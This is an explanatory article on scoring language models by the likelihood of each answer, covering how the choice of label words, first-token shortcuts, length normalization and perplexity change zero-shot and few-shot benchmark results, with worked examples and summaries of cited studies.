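# Scoring language models by label likelihood: how verbalizers, perplexity and answer format shape zero-shot and few-shot results

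## How a language model is graded without training it

Label-likelihood scoring tests a language model on questions that have a fixed set of answers. The tester gives the model a prompt, measures the probability the model assigns to each candidate answer, and takes the most probable one as the model's prediction. The test requires no additional training, and the model doesn't generate any text. Researchers use the method for tasks such as sentiment classification, story completion and exam questions.

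The tester has to choose which words stand for each class, how to turn probabilities into scores, and how to present the options in the prompt. Each choice can change the measured accuracy.

### Tokens, probabilities and prompts

A language model takes a text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, about 50,000 for GPT-3. Given "The capital of France is", a decent model puts most of the probability on " Paris" and spreads the rest over all the other tokens. To produce these probabilities, the model first computes a raw number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1.

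An answer often takes more than one token. Its probability is then a product: the probability of the first token given the prompt, times the probability of the second token given the prompt and the first token, and so on. Products of small numbers shrink fast, so testers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and everything less likely is negative. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$:

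$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

An answer's raw score is the sum of the natural log probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives " not" a probability of 0.04 after some prompt, and " good" a probability of 0.5 after " not", then "not good" has probability 0.02 and a raw score of −3.22 − 0.69 = −3.91.

The prompt is the text that the tester feeds in. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, split it into a format, a set of solved examples, and the order of those examples. The format is a template: fixed wording with slots for the input and the label. The solved examples are demonstrations. (Zhao and colleagues call them "training examples", which is a bit confusing, since no training takes place.)

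The older way to get a language model to do a task is fine-tuning, which updates the model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training) using labelled examples, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, contrasted this with settings in which the weights stay fixed, so the model keeps nothing from one prompt to the next. In few-shot testing the prompt includes several demonstrations of the task, while in zero-shot testing it has only an instruction or a bare question. GPT-3's context window held 2,048 tokens, which was usually enough for 10 to 100 demonstrations.

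Part of what a model gets from demonstrations is information about what the tester wants. Brown and colleagues call the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, since even a person may not guess the right format from an instruction alone. On StoryCloze, a test of picking the right ending for a short story, GPT-3 scored 83.2% with no demonstrations and 87.7% with 70. Brown and colleagues leave open whether a model learns a task from its demonstrations or recognizes one from training.

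### One film review from start to finish

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with a sentiment prompt. Its template is "Input:", a slot for the review, "Sentiment:", and a slot for the label. Two demonstrations and one test review fill the slots, and the last label slot stays empty:

```
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
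```

The tester now needs a verbalizer, which maps each class to the string whose probability they will measure. Here the positive class maps to " Positive" and the negative class to " Negative", so these two strings are the candidates.

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, describe the next steps as they built them into the LM Evaluation Harness, a popular open-source testing program. The program appends a candidate to the prompt and runs the model over the combined text. One run gives next-token probabilities at every position, so the program can look up the probability the model gave to each of the candidate's tokens and add the logarithms. It scores the other candidates the same way and picks the one with the highest score. If every candidate is a single token, as is likely here, one run is enough for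 all of them, because the next-token probabilities after the prompt include every candidate.

Many tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, attach a space to the word that follows it, so " Positive" and "Positive" are different tokens. A stray space at the end of the prompt can therefore produce a token sequence that was rare in the model's training data. The Harness prevents most of these cases by moving the space to the start of each candidate.

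In a made-up example, the model gives " Positive" a probability of 0.60 and " Negative" 0.15. The raw scores are −0.51 and −1.90, so the prediction is positive. The other 0.25 belongs to the rest of the vocabulary, such as " Great" or " Very", and the rule doesn't use it. A tester who wants class probabilities that add up to 1 can divide both numbers by 0.75, which gives 0.80 and 0.20 and leaves the prediction unchanged.

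The correct label for "Amazing." is positive, so the model gets a point. The tester then puts the next review in the last slot, keeps the demonstrations, and repeats:

| Test review | Score of " Positive" | Score of " Negative" | Prediction | Correct label | Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazing. | −0.51 | −1.90 | positive | positive | 1 |
| I left after twenty minutes. | −1.61 | −0.69 | negative | negative | 1 |
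| Not the disaster I expected. | −1.39 | −0.80 | negative | positive | 0 |
| A waste of a good cast. | −1.20 | −1.05 | negative | negative | 1 |

Three points out of four is an accuracy of 75%, compared with an average of 50% for random guessing. The last review counts as much as the first, even though the model scored its two labels almost equally (0.30 and 0.35). Multiple-choice exams are scored the same way, and the candidates can be either the text of each answer or its letter.

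### Where the method comes from

The word "verbalizer" comes from a method that does involve training. *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (Schick and Schütze, January 2020) proposed pattern-verbalizer pairs. A pattern turns an input into text with one blank, and a verbalizer maps each label to one word that could fill the blank. For restaurant reviews with one to five stars, one of the paper's patterns adds "All in all, it was" and a blank after the review. The verbalizer maps the five ratings to "terrible", "bad", "okay", "good" and "great".

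Schick and Schütze used RoBERTa, a masked language model, which can fill a blank anywhere in a text. With no labelled examples, it averaged 69.5% accuracy on a news dataset with four topics, where guessing gets 25%. They mainly wanted the pattern-verbalizer pairs as a starting point for fine-tuning. With ten labelled examples and a large amount of unlabelled text, their full training method reached 87.5% on the same dataset.

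In May 2020, Brown and colleagues graded GPT-3 without training it on each task, using essentially the same method testers use today. GPT-3 only predicts the text that comes next, so the answer has to come last. For multiple-choice tasks, they put demonstrations in the prompt, added the test question, and compared the likelihood of each possible completion, on most tasks averaging over its tokens. For two-way classification, they gave the classes meaningful names, such as "True" and "False" instead of 0 and 1, and compared likelihoods in the same way.

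### Who uses it in 2026

A base model has only learned to predict text. When given a question, it may well continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. An instruction-tuned model has had further training on requests and suitable responses, so it tends to answer. Label-likelihood scoring suits base models because it doesn't depend on a well-formed reply.

*DataOrchestra* (2026), a study of how to clean training data, ranks candidate answers by likelihood because the models it trains from scratch follow instructions poorly early on. For science and mathematics benchmarks that call for free-form answers, it has the model write out its reasoning and checks the final result.

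Much of this testing happens on checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) describes a common situation in which a developer who can't decide between several training datasets trains a small proxy model on each one, scores the proxies, and chooses the dataset whose proxy did best. Qian and colleagues study this with 26 models of two billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. A flaw in the scoring can lead the developer to train the large model on the wrong data.

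Researchers also use label likelihood to compare finished base models. *OPEN-1B* (2026) compares a new one-billion-parameter base model with an older one, OLMo 2 1B, under OLMES, a public standard for multiple-choice tests. The method needs little computing, because scoring a candidate takes at most one run of the model over a short text. By contrast, post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoner, often involves longer outputs. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later family of fully open models, evaluating checkpoints takes a larger share of the computing at that stage, partly because reasoning models write so much.

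Instruction-tuned models can also be graded by likelihood if their weights are public. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) grades Google's Gemma 4 models by the likelihood of each answer option when thinking mode is off, and by the answer in the last line the model writes when thinking mode is on.

Grading a model by likelihood requires token probabilities, which many companies don't provide for their closed models. Biderman and colleagues complain that this forces outside evaluators either to grade written answers or to trust the developer's own numbers. Even a large developer such as DeepSeek has this problem. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports how well models predict the company's internal documents, but it mainly covers DeepSeek's own base models because such tests are impossible through other companies' interfaces.

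Some comparisons mix two scoring procedures. In *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 1,500 university mathematics questions with three options each. They scored the five open models by likelihood. The three closed models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, had to write the number of the chosen option in a fixed format, and any other reply counted as wrong. The best open model got 89.4% and the best closed one 90.9%, but the 1.5-point gap is hard to interpret because the two models were scored differently.

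Raimondi and colleagues prefer likelihood scoring when it is available. It always yields the same scores for the same prompt, while sampled text varies, and it avoids errors from a program misreading the model's reply. The second advantage has probably shrunk for instruction-tuned models, since every written answer in *On-Policy Self-Training* was readable, but it remains a good reason to score base models by likelihood.

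Evaluators mostly grade frontier chat models on what they write. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, likelihood scoring is more common up to the end of pretraining, the long first stage that produces a base model, while checking a written answer against the correct one is standard afterwards. Reasoning models have furthered the shift toward grading written answers, because they work through a problem at length before answering, and scoring the options straight after the question leaves out that work.

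### From a score to a claim about the model

The procedure measures how often the correct string scores higher than the other strings. Testers usually want to draw a broader conclusion, for example that a model can tell praise from complaint, or that one model does so better than another. They need six premises to infer this from the measurement.

1. **The chosen strings express the classes equally well.** " Positive" has to be as natural a name for praise as " Negative" is for complaint. Schick, Schmid and Schütze (2020), in *Automatically Identifying Words That Can Serve as Labels for Few-Shot Text Classification*, give the ideal: a label's word should fit the blank if and only if the label is correct.

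2. **Scores of strings of different length are comparable.** Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1. A tester who compares "good" with "not good at all" has to assume that the difference in length doesn't matter, or that some correction takes care of it.

3. **A string's general likelihood does not decide the outcome.** Some words are common in almost any text. The winning candidate should win because of this particular review, and not because the model would have favoured the same word after any review.

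4. **The format does not hide what the model knows.** A model might classify a review correctly under one template and fail under another that asks for the same thing in a layout it can't follow. The tester assumes that a wrong prediction reflects missing ability.

5. **The top candidate is what the model would answer.** The rule compares only the strings on the tester's list. In the film example a quarter of the probability lay elsewhere, and a model free to write might have begun with a different word, or reasoned its way to the other label.

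6. **Any remaining error is equal across the models compared.** If the test costs one model five points, it should cost the other model five points as well, including when one is far larger or has had a different kind of training.

How much each premise matters depends on the claim. A developer who only wants to know which of two models is better can tolerate biased scores if the bias affects both models equally. Someone who wants to report that a single model classifies 75% of reviews correctly needs the premises about the strings, their lengths, their general likelihoods, the format and the top candidate all to hold.

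## The words that stand for the classes

The first premise was that the chosen strings express the classes equally well. In the film example the strings were " Positive" and " Negative", but the tester could just as well have used " great" and " terrible", or " good" and " bad". The model would have given each pair different probabilities. In some experiments, changing the strings affects the score more than changing the model.

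### One word, several words or learned words

*In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) writes the verbalizer as a function $v : C \to V^*$, where $C$ is the set of classes and $V^*$ is the set of all token sequences the vocabulary allows. For a prompt $x$, the prediction is then:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in C} P(v(c) \mid x)$$

The strings a verbalizer assigns to classes don't have to make sense. It can map the class of cat pictures to "cat" or "blorp", and the tester can translate the highest-scoring string back into a class as long as no two classes share a string.

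With one word per class, the tester ignores all the other ways to say the same thing. After a glowing review, a model may spread its probability over " great", " good" and " excellent". So the tester can give each class a set of words $W(c)$ and score the class by the sum or the mean of their probabilities:

$$s_{\text{sum}}(c) = \sum_{w \in W(c)} P(w \mid x) \qquad\qquad s_{\text{mean}}(c) = \frac{1}{|W(c)|} \sum_{w \in W(c)} P(w \mid x)$$

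Suppose the positive class has " great" (0.10), " good" (0.06) and " excellent" (0.02), while the negative class has only " terrible" (0.12). Summing gives 0.18 against 0.12, so the review counts as positive, but averaging gives 0.06 against 0.12, so it counts as negative. The sum favours the class with more words, while the mean lowers a class's score for including rare ones. The two rules always agree when both classes have the same number of words.

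A tester with labelled examples can also let a program choose the words. The program tries many verbalizers from a pool $S$ and keeps the one that gets the most of $n$ labelled examples $(x_i, c_i)$ right:

$$v^* = \arg\max_{v \in S} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{c}_v(x_i) = c_i\right]$$

Here $\hat{c}_v(x_i)$ is the prediction under verbalizer $v$, and the bracket equals 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if not. Other searches work the same way but use a different measure of fit.

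A soft verbalizer replaces the label words with one trained vector $e_c$ per class. To compute an ordinary token's logit, the model takes the dot product of its internal vector for the current position, $h(x)$, and that token's vector. A soft verbalizer uses $e_c$ in place of the token's vector, so that $P(c \mid x) \propto \exp(h(x) \cdot e_c)$. Training these vectors requires labelled data, so this is closer to fine-tuning than to testing a model as it is.

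### Scoring only the first token

Some researchers score only the first token of each label. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) did this in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, assuming that no two labels start with the same token. One of their datasets labels sentences as subjective or objective. Meta's LLaMA tokenizer keeps "objective" whole but splits "subjective" into "subject" and "ive".

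Scoring only the first token is harmless here. Once the prompt had shown the label "subjective" once, LLaMA-7B gave "ive" an average probability of 0.9998 after "subject". Leaving out "ive" changes the raw score by about 0.0002, which could only matter in a near-perfect tie. This measurement covers only few-shot prompts. Without demonstrations, "subject" might be the start of "subject to" or "subject matter", and then the first token's probability overstates the label's.

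The shortcut fails for "very positive" and "very negative". Both start with the same token, which cancels out when the tester compares their raw scores:

$$\log P(\text{very positive} \mid x) - \log P(\text{very negative} \mid x) = \log p(\text{positive} \mid x, \text{very}) - \log p(\text{negative} \mid x, \text{very})$$

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, measured both parts of the labels "very positive" and "very negative" on three base models with one to eight billion parameters, using eight demonstrations. The probability of "very" was between 0.74 and 0.98 whether the demonstrations were all "very positive", all "very negative" or mixed. The probability of "positive" after "very" was 0.80 to 0.86 when all demonstrations were positive, and 0.05 to 0.17 when all were negative. Scoring only the first token would therefore produce a tie between the two labels on every review. It would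 also produce a tie between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" in a survey question, even if the other options have different first tokens.

A tester can also look up the wrong token, such as "positive" without the space before it. Kossen and colleagues warn that this mistake can significantly lower measured performance.

### What changing the words does to the score

The most thorough recent test of label words is by Li, Zhao and Scarton (2025), in *Label Set Optimization via Activation Distribution Kurtosis for Zero-Shot Classification*. They studied stance classification, where the model decides whether a text supports or opposes a claim. The task suits such a test because every dataset has its own names for the classes, such as "for" and "against", "pro" and "con", or "agree" and "refute". Li and colleagues collected synonyms from a dictionary database and from Anthropic's Claude,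 then removed the unsuitable ones by hand. They ran three instruction-tuned models on nine datasets without demonstrations, changing only the label words.

The prompt listed the options and the model wrote its answer, so this isn't quite label-likelihood scoring. But in more than 95% of cases the model wrote exactly one of the options. The score is macro-F1, the average of the classes' F1 scores. A class gets a high F1 if the model finds most of its texts and seldom puts other texts in it.

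| Dataset and original words | Model | Worst words | Original words | Best words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scd (for, against) | Llama 3 8B | 0.639 | 0.709 | 0.759 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.629 | 0.749 | 0.769 |
| | Flan-T5-xl 3B | 0.449 | 0.631 | 0.776 |
| ibmcs (pro, con) | Llama 3 8B | 0.592 | 0.679 | 0.834 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.300 | 0.759 | 0.898 |
| | Flan-T5-xl 3B | 0.807 | 0.939 | 0.960 |

The gap between the best and worst words was above 0.1 for every model on every dataset, and above 0.2 on more than half of the datasets. The choice of words can also change the ranking of models. On scd, Flan-T5-xl is clearly last with the original words, but level with the two Llama models when each model uses its best words. Those best scores are somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues chose the words using the same examples on which they report the scores.

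Very low scores often come from a model that gives nearly the same answer to everything. On one dataset, Flan-T5-xl almost always answered "support" when the labels were "support", "deny" and "neither". In an earlier version of the paper under the same title, Li, Zhao and Scarton (2024) report that "supportive" and "opposed" were the worst pair for Llama 3.1 on seven of the nine datasets, because the model answered "supportive" too often. No set of words was best for Llama 3.1 on more than half of the datasets, so at least for this model, it seems easier to learn which words to avoid than which to use.

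The order of the options made little difference on average. But reordering a good set of words could lower its score by more than 0.2 and never raised it by as much as 0.1, while some poor sets improved a lot. Longer labels, such as "agree with the claim" instead of "agree", also made little difference on average, though one good set's score fell by more than 0.2 with Llama 3 and one poor set's score rose by 0.2 with Llama 3.1.

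Li and colleagues also propose a way to choose the words without labelled examples, called LOADS. They noticed that good label words tend to go with fewer extreme activations in the model's last layer. LOADS measures this by kurtosis, which is high if a few values lie far from the rest:

$$\text{Kurtosis}[N] = \frac{E[(N-\mu)^4]}{\left(E[(N-\mu)^2]\right)^2}$$

$N$ stands for the activations and $\mu$ for their mean. The method runs the model on 100 texts with each set of words and keeps the set with the lowest average kurtosis. With Llama 3, the chosen words beat the original ones on held-out test data for all 11 datasets, including two topic datasets, and raised the ibmcs score from 0.55 to 0.77. With the larger Flan-T5-xxl, they did worse on 4 of the 11, twice by 0.14. One of those two was AG News, which was in Flan-T5's training data, probably with the original label words. Kurtosis is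 therefore a useful hint for some models, but a tester can't rely on it for all of them.

Using several words per class is an older remedy. In *kNN-Prompt*, Shi, Michael and colleagues (2022) built "fuzzy verbalizers" for GPT-2 large (774 million parameters). They started with one word per class, added its synonyms and its five nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors, and summed the probabilities of all the words in each class. The negative class, for example, included " silly" as well as " terrible". Average accuracy over nine classification tasks rose from 56.2% to 63.4%, with no demonstrations and no change to the model. Correcting for frequent words achieves part of the same gain.

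When Li and colleagues added the probabilities of synonyms to those of the original label words, the scores hardly changed. Their prompts listed the options, and the models put nearly all their probability on the listed words. The prompts for GPT-2 didn't name the labels, so the model could put its probability on other words. Word sets are therefore mostly useful when the prompt doesn't name the labels.

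Another approach is to train the model on varied labels. *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (2026) tested this on a small classifier whose users supply the label names with each request. Accuracy improved when the labels were unfamiliar ordinary words, but not when they were abbreviations or opaque codes.

### Whether the meaning matters once there are demonstrations

Demonstrations show the model which words to use. They might also make the meaning of those words irrelevant, since a model could learn from the examples to label bad reviews "foo" and good ones "bar".

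*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six models with up to 175 billion parameters on 26 datasets, normally with 16 demonstrations. Giving each demonstration a label chosen at random from the task's real labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points compared with correct labels. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by another 5 to 16 points under the usual scoring method. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly show the model the possible labels, the kind of text and the format, and that the pairing of texts with labels matters little.

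Kossen and colleagues disagree. They repeated the random-label experiment on LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models, and measured the probability of the correct label as well as accuracy. When a model could do the task at all, random labels almost always made its predictions worse. For LLaMA-2 70B on SST-2, a set of film reviews, the average log-probability of the correct label fell by 0.51, so a typical probability shrank by a factor of about 1.7. This may not change accuracy, because a prediction stays correct as long as the right label is still the most probable. They also point out that 16 demonstrations are few, that only one of Min and colleagues' models had more than 20 billion parameters, and that some of the original scores may have been close to chance, where random labels can't lower them much.

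Kossen and colleagues' other experiment is harder to dispute. They took private messages between two of the paper's authors and had models guess who wrote each one. No model could have seen these messages in training, yet nearly all the models beat chance, so they must have learned from the prompt how to match messages to authors.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) tested models with flipped labels, which are consistently wrong, whereas random labels carry no information. They labelled every positive review in the prompt "negative" and every negative one "positive", and did the same on other two-way tasks. They still scored the test questions against the correct answers, so a model that follows the demonstrations should score far below 50%. Small models mostly stayed at or above chance, while OpenAI's text-davinci-002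 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The size of that model isn't public, but Google's PaLM models, which come in three known sizes, showed the same trend, with a low of 31%.

Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". This can reduce any model's accuracy, but small models lost much more. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored at chance with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters and well above chance with 540 billion. Instruction tuning made PaLM better at learning the "foo" and "bar" labels but worse at following flipped labels. This isn't a general rule, since text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned.

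The difference between small and large models looks less sharp in later work. Kossen and colleagues filled the context window with flipped demonstrations, and models between 7 and 70 billion parameters learned to predict the flipped labels better than chance. But their predictions stayed less certain than with normal labels, and adding more demonstrations eventually stopped narrowing the gap. The models learned arbitrary labels such as "A" and "B" faster than flipped labels but more slowly than normal ones.

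Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested flipped labels on eight newer models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 92.5% on SST-2 with correct labels and 47.4% with flipped ones. The flipped demonstrations changed its predictions, but not enough to reverse them. Krishna Kumar takes this as proof that small models can't override the meaning of labels, citing an "override rate" of zero. That rate counts predictions that match both the true label and its opposite, so it would be zero for any model. The accuracy figures are evidence for the claim, but they cover only up to eight demonstrations and an instruction that still asked for the normal labels.

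Liu's 2026 experiments show how strongly demonstrations fix the set of possible answers. The task was to name the animal that fits a description. When the demonstrations used nonsense labels such as "foo", "vex" and "orb", four models put 42 to 67% of their probability on those labels and less than 0.2% on "dog", the correct answer. In a version with four animals, accuracy was 45 to 73% with random labels, compared with 78 to 92% with balanced labels. This is a much bigger loss than Min and colleagues found, although the test has only 20 items and very simple descriptions. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of how to detect illegal advertising, also reports that the meaning of labels matters more with many classes than with two.

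Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, propose that a model first works out the answer and then translates it into the label words. To test this, they ran a model on one question with the labels "true" and "false", where it answered "true". They copied its internal state at one layer into a run on another question, with the labels "cat" and "dog" in their place, where it would have answered "dog". If the copied state holds the answer but not yet the word, the second run should produce "cat". In Google's Gemma-7B this happened at least 70% of the time in nearly all settings when the state came from layers 18 to 20. With later layers, the output was increasingly "true", so by then the state already held the word. The same pattern appeared in models with up to 70 billion parameters, on tasks they could do well.

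If this is right, a low score with strange labels can mean that the model solved the task but failed to translate its answer into the label. A tester who wants to measure whether the model can solve the task should use natural words as labels, and the demonstrations should contain exactly the strings being scored. Arbitrary labels are better for measuring whether a model can learn a new pairing from its prompt. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models* uses "blorp" for this purpose.

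### Tuned words and fixed words

If a tester tries several sets of words and keeps the best, the way they choose determines whether the result still counts as zero-shot. Aarab (2026), in *BTZSC*, a benchmark for zero-shot text classification, uses the term only if no labelled examples from the task went into training or model selection. Picking words by their accuracy on 200 labelled reviews fails this standard, even if the prompt contains no demonstrations. Examples used to tune the verbalizer also count in few-shot testing, so a test with 16 demonstrations and a verbalizer tuned on 200 more examples has used 216 labelled examples.

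It is often unclear whether a published result counts as zero-shot. Shi and colleagues call their main evaluation zero-shot, but they chose their method's settings in development experiments. LOADS ranks the words without using labels, but Li and colleagues made sure that their sample included every class, which takes some knowledge of the labels. A researcher who tries five pairs of words by hand and reports the best has also done a small search, usually without mentioning it.

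Tuning the verbalizer also inflates the reported score if that score comes from the same examples used for the search. With 100 examples and a true accuracy of 75%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 / 100}$, or about 4.3 points. If 20 verbalizers were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would look about 8 points better than it is. The actual inflation is smaller because every verbalizer is scored on the same examples, which makes their errors correlated. Scoring the chosen verbalizer on fresh examples removes the inflation.

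Someone who wants to deploy a classifier and has 200 labelled examples should use them for tuning. A comparison of models should use the same search and the same number of examples for every model, and the report should give that number.

Aarab instead used one fixed set of label descriptions for all 38 models in BTZSC. For Amazon reviews, the description is "The overall sentiment within the Amazon product review is" followed by "positive" or "negative". Aarab took the wording from an earlier project by other researchers and didn't adjust it for any model or dataset. This requires no labelled data, and nobody can favour a model by giving it better wording.

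The same words don't work equally well for every model, as Flan-T5-xl's results on scd show. In BTZSC, Qwen3-4B has an average F1 of 0.65 and Llama 3.2 3B only 0.43. Some of that gap could be due to the wording, but testers can't tell how much from a single verbalizer. Wording probably doesn't explain most of the gap, because the average covers 22 datasets with different labels, so the effects of poor word choices should partly even out. A tester could check by choosing three or four verbalizers in advance, running all of them on every model, and reporting the range of scores. If one model is ahead with every verbalizer, the choice of words isn't the reason.

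## Perplexity, probability and the length of the answer

Sentiment labels are usually one word each, but answers to an exam question can range from a single word to a full sentence. Scoring such answers relies on the second premise, that scores of strings of different lengths are comparable. Raw scores often aren't, because each additional token can only lower the score, which tends to favor short answers.

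An answer can't get a higher raw score than a shorter answer it begins with. For example, " water vapour" can't outscore " water", because every text that begins with " water vapour" also begins with " water". Adding a line break to the end of both candidates fixes this, since the score then measures the probability of each candidate as a complete answer. Longer answers still tend to score lower, so many testers divide the score by the answer's length.

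### Raw scores and averages

There are several ways to measure length. Write $|y|_{\text{tok}}$ for the number of tokens in an answer $y$ and $|y|_{\text{char}}$ for the number of characters. The three most common scores are:

$$s_{\text{raw}}(y) = \log P(y \mid x) \qquad s_{\text{tok}}(y) = \frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{|y|_{\text{tok}}} \qquad s_{\text{char}}(y) = \frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{|y|_{\text{char}}}$$

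Some programs measure answer length in bytes instead of characters. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an unaccented English letter takes one byte, so the two counts are nearly the same for English text. A Greek letter takes two bytes and most Chinese characters take three, so the choice can matter if some of the answer options contain formulas or foreign words.

Perplexity is another way to write the per-token average. It is a standard measure of how well a model predicts a text, and Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* computes it as the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token:

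$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp(-s_{\text{tok}}(y))$$

A perplexity of 6 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among six equally likely tokens. The answer with the lowest perplexity has the highest average log-probability per token. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces a model's knowledge back to its training data, uses the inverse of perplexity, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

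"The most probable answer" and "the answer with the lowest perplexity" sound like the same thing, and they are the same if all the candidates have equally many tokens. Otherwise they can differ. Take an invented example in which the question is what the Earth's outer core consists of, and the candidates are " rock" and " liquid iron alloy":

| | " rock" | " liquid iron alloy" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
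| Tokens | 1 | 3 | |
| Characters, including spaces | 5 | 18 | |
| Raw score | −2.5 | −5.4 | " rock" |
| Average per token | −2.5 | −1.8 | " liquid iron alloy" |
| Perplexity | 12.2 | 6.0 | " liquid iron alloy" |
| Average per character | −0.50 | −0.30 | " liquid iron alloy" |

The model gives the wrong answer, " rock", a probability of 8.2% and the right answer, " liquid iron alloy", 0.45%. The wrong answer is therefore 18 times as probable, but it also has twice the perplexity. The raw score measures how likely a string is to come next, while the per-token average measures how predictable its tokens are. Neither quite measures which answer the model treats as correct, which is what the tester wants to know.

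Raimondi and colleagues chose length-normalized scores for university mathematics questions so that short answers such as "(0,0)" wouldn't have an advantage. Their concern is reasonable, but dividing by length causes other problems, including one related to how the tokenizer splits the answer.

### The same probabilities with a different tokenizer

Suppose a second model gives both answers the same probabilities as the first, but its tokenizer splits " liquid iron alloy" into two tokens instead of three. The raw score for that answer is still −5.4, but its per-token average is now −2.7, which is lower than the −2.5 for " rock", so the second model picks " rock". It gets the question wrong and the first model gets it right only because their tokenizers split the answer differently.

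The per-character average is still −0.30, because it doesn't depend on how the tokenizer splits the text. EleutherAI, the research group behind the LM Evaluation Harness, says the Harness doesn't report per-token scores because they do depend on the tokenizer. For every multiple-choice task, the Harness reports two accuracies: "acc", which uses the raw score, and "acc_norm", which uses the average per byte. Brown and colleagues used the per-token average for GPT-3 on most tasks, so a comparison between a published GPT-3 result and a new Harness result may involve different scoring rules as well as different models.

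Tokenization can also change which label wins within a single model. The LLaMA tokenizer splits "subjective" into two tokens but keeps "objective" as one. If the raw scores are −1.0 for "subjective" and −0.8 for "objective", then "objective" wins. Averaging over tokens raises "subjective" to −0.5 and leaves "objective" at −0.8, so "subjective" wins instead. Its second token, "ive", is nearly certain, so it barely changes the raw score but doubles the divisor.

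*Under the Influence* (2026), a study of methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, found both kinds of bias in its own scoring. Its grammar tests use pairs of nearly identical sentences, and a model passes if it scores the grammatical one higher. The tokenizer split "himself" into two tokens but kept the other reflexive pronouns whole, so the summed score counted too many of the "himself" pairs as passed. In another set of pairs, the grammatical sentence had an extra word, and length normalization caused a model to pass when it shouldn't have. The study uses the summed score for its main results but reports both.

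Per-character averages avoid the dependence on the tokenizer, but they have smaller problems. A tester has to decide whether to count the space before an answer as one of its characters, and this choice affects short answers most. Leaving the space out of the count lowers the average for " rock" from −0.50 to −0.63, but the average for " liquid iron alloy" only from −0.30 to −0.32. Length in characters is also a rough measure of how much information an answer contains, since a long chemical name and a short phrase can have the same number of letters.

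### Perplexity over the question and the answer together

So far, the average has covered only the tokens of the answer. Some programs instead join the question and the answer into one text and compute the perplexity of the whole text. This can change the ranking of the candidates, even though the question is the same for all of them. If the program only added up log-probabilities, the question would contribute the same amount to every total. But perplexity uses the average per token, and the number of tokens differs between candidates, so the question's contribution differs too.

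Suppose the question has 20 tokens. In one case its wording is hard to predict, with a total log-probability of −60. In the other case the wording is familiar, and the total is −20. The scores of the two answers, given the question, are the same as before:

| Question's total | Average with " rock" | Average with " liquid iron alloy" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| −60 | −62.5 / 21 = −2.98 | −65.4 / 23 = −2.84 | " liquid iron alloy" |
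| −20 | −22.5 / 21 = −1.07 | −25.4 / 23 = −1.10 | " rock" |

The winner changes even though the model gives each answer the same probability in both cases. The longer answer has two more tokens than " rock" and a raw score that is 2.9 lower, so each additional token lowers the score by an average of 1.45. If the text ending in " rock" averages below −1.45 per token, the additional tokens raise the average and the longer answer wins; if it averages above that, the longer answer loses.

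To see this in general, let $T$ be the question's total log-probability, $N$ its number of tokens, and $a = T/N$ its average. For an answer with raw score $S$ and $m$ tokens:

$$\frac{T + S}{N + m} = a + \frac{S - ma}{N + m}$$

When the prompt is much longer than the answers, $N + m$ is nearly the same for all of them, so the ranking depends mostly on $S - ma$. Since $a$ is negative, this is the raw score plus a bonus for each answer token. The bonus is 3 per token for the hard-to-predict question and 1 for the familiar one. If a model has memorized a question, the bonus is close to zero and the rule is almost the same as the raw score. Demonstrations are part of the prompt, so adding them also changes the bonus, which can partly explain why zero-shot and few-shot results differ.

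OpenCompass, a popular open-source evaluation platform, uses this method for base models on multiple-choice questions, and grades chat models on what they write. According to its *FAQ*, it joins each option to the context, calculates the perplexity of each sequence, and chooses the option with the lowest. The method is safe if the candidates are single letters, because then all the sequences have the same length. But an example in OpenCompass' *Prompt Template* has four candidates: "A", "B", "C" and "None of them is true." The last is several tokens longer than the others, so its chances of being chosen depend on how predictable the question is.

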